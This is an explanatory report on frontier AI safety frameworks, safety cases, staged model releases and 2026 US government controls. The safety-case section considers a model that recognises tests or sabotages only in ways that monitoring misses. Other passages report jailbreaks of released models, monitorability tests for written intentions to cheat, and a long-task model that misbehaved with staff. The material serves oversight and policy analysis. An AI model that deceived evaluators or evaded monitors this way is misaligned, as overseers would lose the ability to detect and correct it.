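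### Tighter and looser commitments

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, a set of protections that strengthen security for the model's weights and guard against its misuse for weapons. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* notes that the company did this as a precaution, without having confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the range of insider threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

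Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, was a larger change. According to *Section 2*, the company now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. It publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and must explain how any significantly more capable model changes the last report. It also gave up its unconditional promise to pause when protections were not ready, arguing that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if its competitors carried on.

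Anthropic had a practical reason to rely less on thresholds. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many tests that might once have ruled a capability out, so the company had to use judgement whatever its policy required. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already warned that without an explicit limit, outsiders cannot easily see when a company starts accepting more risk. The Risk Reports give readers more information than before, but they don't provide a fixed limit to compare it with.

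OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than that developer. The second condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its requirements in one step, but if several companies had such a rule, each could keep lowering its requirements in response to the others.

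OpenAI moved towards stricter rules in August 2026, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring uses about 20% more computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

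It was less clear who inside OpenAI would apply the stricter rules. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, the researchers recorded a score, the framework passages supporting it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

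Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
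| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the widest gap, though it should be the easiest to close because companies can copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such an executive in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. For loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes, they mostly described research they hoped to do. They often qualified the most important actions, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider".

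A low score does not prove that a company behaves badly. The researchers assessed written commitments, which may be stricter or looser than practice, and focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. Nuclear power is also a demanding comparison for such a young industry. That objection applies less to the combined score of 54%, which counts only practices that at least one AI company had already adopted. The scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's 2026 changes.

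### Safety cases

A threshold tells a company when it needs protections, but someone still has to judge whether the protections are good enough. In a safety case, the company has to argue for that conclusion in writing, with evidence for each step. Safety cases for frontier AI mostly use three kinds of argument:

- An inability argument holds that the model lacks the dangerous capability.
- A control argument holds that the protections would prevent harm even from a capable model.
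- An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Suppose a company wants to show that, when its staff use a model, fewer than one task in 1,000 ends in a harmful action that nobody notices. In 300 test tasks, the model attempted nothing harmful, so its true rate of attempts is probably no higher than 1%. In staged sabotage exercises, the company's monitoring missed 5% of attempts. Together these give

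1% × 5% = 0.05%,

or one task in 2,000, which meets the target.

Because the argument is written down, a reviewer can challenge each step. The model may have behaved well because it recognised the tests, or real sabotage may be subtler than the staged kind. The multiplication also assumes that the monitoring would catch the model's own attempts as often as the staged ones. If the model acted only in ways the monitoring would miss, the rate of unnoticed harm could be as high as 1%, ten times the limit.

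In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, making AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. The first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of model misbehaviour.

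### A review at each stage

In November 2026 OpenAI set out how a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Each move requires a safety review of both the model and its protections. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes what changes at each move:

| Move | What the model can newly reach | What OpenAI does first |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, replays records of staff coding work, and installs the filters against biological and cyber misuse that the public version will have |
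| From staff use to release | Far more users, some of them hostile | Runs more safety tests and automated attacks, reviews the alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model, it is no longer isolated, so its behaviour and the filters matter more. Tests of how easily people can monitor a model check, for instance, whether it writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning, where a monitor can find it. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

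OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case that shows why a separate review before staff use is sensible. In July 2026 OpenAI gave some staff a model trained for very long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. A review before release would have come too late, because staff were already using the model.

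### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that it had not crossed CB-2, the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Much of the published evidence comes from an exercise in which experts used the model on demanding research problems. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

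| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score of any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Bacteriophage participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who thought so | 14 of 16 |

Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but had poor judgement. The model cited studies that were only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Mythos Preview had shown similar weaknesses in the spring, when it favoured over-complicated plans and could not reliably tell which approaches would work.

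The feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision, because a model that cannot produce a workable plan does not replace a leading expert. The time savings may count against it. The graders estimated that the model did 15 days' work in 16 hours, or two working days. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, describes the assessment as a test of whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. If acceleration is enough, the time savings are evidence that Mythos 5.2 is close to the threshold or past it. But the 15 days are an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model, and do not come from a comparison with teams that worked without it.

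Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card in detail, agreed with the decision and thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have made the model dangerous enough to meet the threshold. He objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered it. He also expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is not convinced that this testing method will detect the resulting jump in capability in advance.

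This doubt is well founded. Suppose one team in ten could already get a workable plan out of a model. In an exercise with eight teams, there would be a 43% chance that none of them did. The advance might also come after release, as people find better tools for the model.

Anthropic could partly answer both objections by attaching consequences to the feasibility score in advance. For example, it could bring in outside experts if a report scored 5, and treat a score of 7 as crossing the threshold. It could also repeat the exercise every few months on models already in use, but that would be expensive because each round takes many experts. MCNAIR criticised this dependence on human testers in its review. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it could find dated from May 2026. Cheap automated tests of whether a model can tell a workable plan from an unworkable one could be run much more often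 and show when a full exercise was worth repeating.

In the meantime, the release conditions limit the harm if the judgement is wrong. The public gets Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 and strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a different threshold, for models that speed up AI research, but Mowshowitz thought that it had. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times.

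### Whether frameworks have changed what companies do

The best evidence of an effect is testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and at other times had asked for more data before a final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, cites this as limited evidence that the nonprofit's oversight works. The testimony shows that a safety body can affect when a model is released, but it doesn't show that a capability threshold prompted either request. Anthropic's precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4 have a clearer link to a threshold.

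Companies have also acted outside their frameworks or neglected parts of them. In July, OpenAI paused its long-task model, which had passed through the existing tests, because staff saw it misbehave. In May 2026, the company published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Under this policy, OpenAI assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

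OpenAI is confident that it complied with the law, and it had assessed both models under its Preparedness Framework. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the company's incidents had just made more pressing. The assessments under the framework do not replace the one missing under the other policy.

A company could comply with its framework without the framework having any effect, because it could set thresholds that only require what it would have done anyway. To tell whether the framework changed its decisions, an outsider would need to know what release date and protections the company had planned before the test results came in, and what it changed afterwards. Suppose a company made 20 release decisions, and test results reached a threshold in 6. If it delayed the model or strengthened its protections in 5 of those 6 cases, but in only 2 of the other 14,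 the framework may well have made a difference. But the company might have been more careful with its most dangerous models even without a framework, so the outsider would also need to read the internal arguments to see whether staff used the threshold to get a delay.

The evaluators now starting work inside OpenAI could collect this evidence. OpenAI says the pilot's rules provide for talking with employees, settling disputes and publishing findings. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" Altman had promised. Evaluators who can study the models but not the release plans could judge whether the protections work, but not whether OpenAI adopted them because of the framework.

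## Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model to successively larger groups, deciding before each expansion whether to continue. Staged release lets the developer find problems while the model affects few people and can still be withdrawn. It also gives defenders time to use the model before attackers can, though each expansion reduces these advantages.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer gives up at this stage |
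|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff | The isolation of the training environment |
| Trusted partners | Organisations the developer has chosen | Control over the individual users, since partners have their own staff and contractors |
| Vetted users | Anyone who applies and meets set criteria | Close knowledge of each user, because approval depends on documents |
| General access | Anyone with an account | The choice of users, so safeguards have to stop attackers |
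| Open weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Monitoring, lasting safeguards and any chance of withdrawal |

Even before the last stage, withdrawing a model stops only new use. An attacker keeps any exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) the model has already written, and a competitor keeps any answers it has collected for distillation.

A small trial can also miss rare problems, just as a small number of test runs can.

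### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued text. In February it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI used the nine months to study the smaller versions with outside researchers. In one survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI could not have withheld the ability much longer.

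At each stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI published model weights, which it could not take back. Companies now more often keep the weights private and vary who may use a model and which safeguards apply.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own systems and simulating attacks on them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners had to keep their findings confidential at first, but Anthropic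 later let them publish the flaws, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

A progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the early results. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

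Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself:

| Step | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752, of which 1,094 were real and serious |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days the industry normally allows before publishing a flaw. It also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

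On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among those with access (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)). Anthropic declined to name the new participants (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026)).

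SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the first day of its release, 7 April, and then used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), one member's work for an outside contractor helped the group get in. Anthropic investigated the report and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had the model before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did.

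There is no sign that the group had a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But each added partner raises the risk of such a leak. If, for illustration, each partner independently had a 1% chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. This is why a developer should set security requirements for partners and watch how they use the model.

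### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, but after it showed the model to the US government, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

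The limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol began on 26 June. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it was meant to show whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still work efficiently. Trusted partners can report refusals and delays that disrupt their work, but they are less help in testing for misuse because few of them have any reason to attack the safeguards. To test for misuse, OpenAI had human experts and automated attackers look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

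CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that no permission was required and companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI first widened the preview to users around the world, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. It then released the model to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

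The preview lasted 13 days, which was long enough to adjust filters but gave defenders very little time. A serious open-source flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch, and users then still had to install the patch. It was also unclear what GPT-5.6 had to achieve before the wider launch. On the day the preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objected that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what standards a company had to meet. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed or the government gave way.

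### One model with different safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners, both built on the same underlying model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable users' requests. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Glasswing partners get the model without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for approved biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the hacking safeguards on. The company can therefore give each group the abilities it needs without training a separate model.

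The classifiers block some harmless work. Anthropic set them cautiously, and they intervened in just under 5% of sessions. Suppose they flag 500 of 10,000 sessions, and only one of the 10,000 is an attack. At least 499 of the flagged sessions would then be harmless. Anthropic also keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

In tests where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks. Outside researchers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI made progress towards one in a short time. A universal jailbreak would be much more serious for Fable than for a weaker model, because it could give any user the hacking skills of Mythos.

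Anthropic still used this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The two models perform almost identically where the safeguards rarely intervene. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Since August, business customers have also been able to use Mythos without instructing it directly. It scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a person has to approve. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so Anthropic needs to make sure customers own the code they submit.

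### Choosing partners

A company choosing trusted partners has to consider how many people each one protects and whether it can keep its access secure. The company can judge about 50 partners individually, but it needs rules for thousands of applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels of access that Anthropic opened on 6 October. All three include Mythos, with safeguards that depend on the level.

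| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

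Individuals have to prove their identity and describe their security work. A firm applying for Red Team Access needs stronger evidence, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without these can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has recently done similar work. Organisations at this level must also run background checks and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

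These rules cover access to one company's models. The US government also has a role in choosing trusted partners under the June executive order, but it has published no criteria for doing so. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu for NIST to write the criteria in consultation with the NSA and CISA. They would be based on function, so a water company could qualify because of the service it runs rather than its contacts in government.

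Liu also proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors of the government's standards for evaluating models. Their funding agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions. Using the centres would take more time and money, though they already have suitable staff and secure buildings.

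The case of CISA supports criteria based on function. The agency was not among the first to get Mythos Preview, although it helps protect the country's critical infrastructure and would be hard to exclude under such criteria. But impostors can use published criteria to learn what to imitate. Anthropic partly addresses this by preferring evidence it can check with someone else, such as a public register, over documents the applicant supplies.

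### Moving forward and pulling back

The evidence for moving to the next stage should match the danger that the stage adds. Before widening access from 50 partners to 200, an operator mainly needs to know that partners can protect their accounts. Before general access, it needs to know how well the safeguards withstand attack. Before publishing weights, it needs evidence that the model is safe without any safeguards.

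The release of Fable 5 shows why operators should set these tests in advance. On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. One week later it released Fable 5 and said that its safeguards were now strong enough. These statements may both have been true, since Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months. But without a stated pass mark, such as a number of hours that experts must spend trying and failing to find a universal jailbreak, outsiders could not judge what had changed.

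A fixed period is easier to plan around than a test. The executive order gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it, and an earlier draft allowed 90. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if testers have not finished by then or disagree with the developer. An operator can avoid this problem by setting both a minimum period and required results for each stage, and naming an official who decides whether to extend it.

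Operators also need to plan for having to withdraw a model. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that this frustrated security and technology companies. Around 100 US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. If Anthropic had already verified its most important users, it might have been able to keep the models available to some defenders throughout.

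A report from Amazon researchers triggered the suspension. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a way to judge such reports more consistently. Developers would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack and how easily others could discover it.

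An operator could tie each level of jailbreak severity to a response. A minor one might call for a better filter, while a severe one might justify blocking all hacking requests or returning to the trusted-partner stage. Shutting down the whole model would then be a last resort.

### The defenders' head start

Early access helps defenders only if they can repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. Their head start is

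H = O − (F + P + I)

O is the number of months from defenders' first access until anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. F, P and I are the months needed to find flaws, write patches and install them.

AISI's measured lag of 4 to 7 months gives a rough value for O. The table applies both ends of that range to three illustrative cases. Each case includes one month for finding flaws, about as long as the first Glasswing partners had taken when Anthropic reported their results. The time for patches ranges from the two-week average to the industry's 90-day limit. The installation times are assumptions.

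| Case | Find | Patch | Install | Head start if O = 7 | Head start if O = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company repairing its own website | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +5 months | +2 months |
| Widely used open-source program | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | +1.5 months | −1.5 months |
| Hospital equipment updated twice a year | 1 | 3 | 6 | −3 months | −6 months |

With the longer lag, the hospital would still be exposed for three months after attackers could download a capable model. Patches can increase the danger for users who are slow to install them, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

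The true value of O for Mythos Preview may be higher. In July, three months after the launch, the open-weight model Kimi K3 was still significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which is about 8 to 14 months after the April launch. If O were 14, the hospital would have a four-month head start.

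However, attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. They might find a jailbreak, steal access or use a competitor's model with weak safeguards. In practice, O is the time until the first of these happens.

The calculation also assumes that maintainers can start on every flaw at once. Anthropic estimated that its scans had already found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws in open-source software. If all 75 known patches came in the 45 days after the launch, maintainers were fixing about 50 flaws a month. One month of searching and six weeks for installation would leave them 4.5 months to fix all 3,900, so they would have to fix about 870 a month, 17 times as many. Maintainers can probably work faster than they did early on, but for open-source software, more people to write patches would help more than another model that finds flaws.

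Withholding an ability that attackers already have gives defenders no head start. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. One of them was the open-weight model Kimi K2.7, so O was already zero for those flaws. A hospital needing ten months would have been ten months too late whether or not Fable 5 was suspended.

An operator can improve the result by giving early access to the defenders who need the most time. Glasswing began mainly with technology companies, many of which can update their own products quickly. Most power, water and healthcare providers joined eight weeks later, even though they often cannot switch off equipment to install an update. They still benefited indirectly, because they rely on software that the first partners were repairing. But those that also had to find flaws in their own systems lost eight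 weeks of their head start.

The formula does not work well for biological weapons. Nobody can vaccinate people against an unknown virus, and developing and distributing a vaccine may take much longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models.

### Favouritism and the power to choose

Staged release gives valuable access to some organisations before others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with access may find flaws and build products that its competitors cannot match. The AI companies can also make money from the restricted models, which gives them a commercial reason to favour large customers.

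Political favouritism is a further danger when the government influences the choice of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly approve one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to detect.

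Published criteria would make favouritism easier to challenge, but power would remain concentrated, since a company could still withdraw access at will and the government could pressure the company. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to host large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals from organisations that a developer turns away. It would need some authority over developers to be effective, and no developer has yet offered to give up the final decision on access.

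### Whether openness helps defenders more

People left out of a stage lose the model's benefits while it lasts. OpenAI raised this objection to its own preview of GPT-5.6, arguing that government-controlled access should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The general public waited only 13 days for GPT-5.6, but a small software company that wanted Mythos in April had to wait much longer.

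Some evidence suggests that wide access to a weaker model can do a lot of good. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic found with the stronger Mythos Preview and reported to them. The comparison is biased towards the wider release, because the 2,100 flaws were not all serious and companies can repair their own code faster than volunteers can. Still, defenders made rapid progress without the most dangerous model.

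Supporters of open weights take this argument further. Defenders can run an open-weight model on confidential code without sending the code to an AI company, adapt the model to their own systems and study how it works. They cannot suddenly lose access to it, as users of Fable and Mythos did in June. Releasing the weights would also remove the developer's power to choose which defenders can use the model.

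But attackers get the same model, without the safeguards. They need only one unrepaired flaw, so defenders have to repair all the important ones. An open release helps defenders most when they can install patches quickly. When flaws are found faster than they can be repaired, as happened in open-source software in May, an open release also gives attackers more flaws to exploit.

A developer cannot take back weights it publishes too early. If it waits too long, it can still publish them the next month, though some people will have gone without protection in the meantime. This is a good reason to wait until the slowest important defenders have a head start. Once another open-weight model has the same dangerous abilities, waiting protects nobody from them, and the developer should decide based on what its own model would add.

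## Voluntary agreements, laws and licensing

A developer releases a model in stages only if it agrees to or a government can require it. In 2026 most pre-release testing was done by voluntary agreement, though the European Union and California had begun to require parts of it by law. The table compares the four main ways a government can get developers to test and disclose.

| Means | What the government learns | What it can compel | Main cost |
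|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | What the developer chooses to share, sometimes including unreleased models | Nothing | Officials may soften criticism to keep their access |
| Duty to publish | The developer's policies and its own account of its tests | Publication and truthful statements | Little for the developer, but outsiders can check only part of what they read |
| Duty to test | Results for the dangers the law names | Testing and, under some laws, access and repairs | Expert time, computing and some delay |
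| Approval before release | Almost anything it asks for, because the developer needs its decision | Delay or refusal | Delay even for harmless models, and political power over which products reach the market |

A government can move from voluntary agreements to laws and then to licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a path that starts with developers notifying the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a safety case for each run, and eventually regulators would approve runs in advance, as they do rocket launches. Regulators could also use independent tests to decide whether a model can be released. Companies that refused to take part would lose access to advanced chips.

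Belfield expected the burden to be light because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Approving releases would now take more work than that suggests, because Anthropic alone released at least five major models between February and November 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States chose voluntary agreement. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director designates these models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA.

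The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government has to protect the model against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders.

The 30 days come before the trusted-partner stage, so the government may see a model long before the public does. If a company plans to release a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 15 October, a full 30-day review would begin on 2 August, more than ten weeks before the public release.

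Another clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to that part of the order, and a later provision leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The order also gives nobody a right to sue under it, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not use it to challenge the delay in court.

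The designation depends entirely on a model's hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was only moderately good at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Companies that take part may face probing questions about a model's design, training data and test results. Storing the answers in federal systems would make those systems an attractive target for spies and criminals.

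### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

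The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis for the controls. The department can send a single company an "is-informed letter" saying that it needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule. The department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

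Mayer Brown found several parts of this unprecedented. The department had never before applied its technology controls to an AI model as such, as distinct from the model's weights or code. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Its opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere.

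One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It warned that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

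A second letter, on 26 June, allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and gave Anthropic's foreign employees access too. The department lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had offered the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. It had also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. These offers go well beyond the executive order's requests to developers.

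Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

### The August framework and the limits on publication

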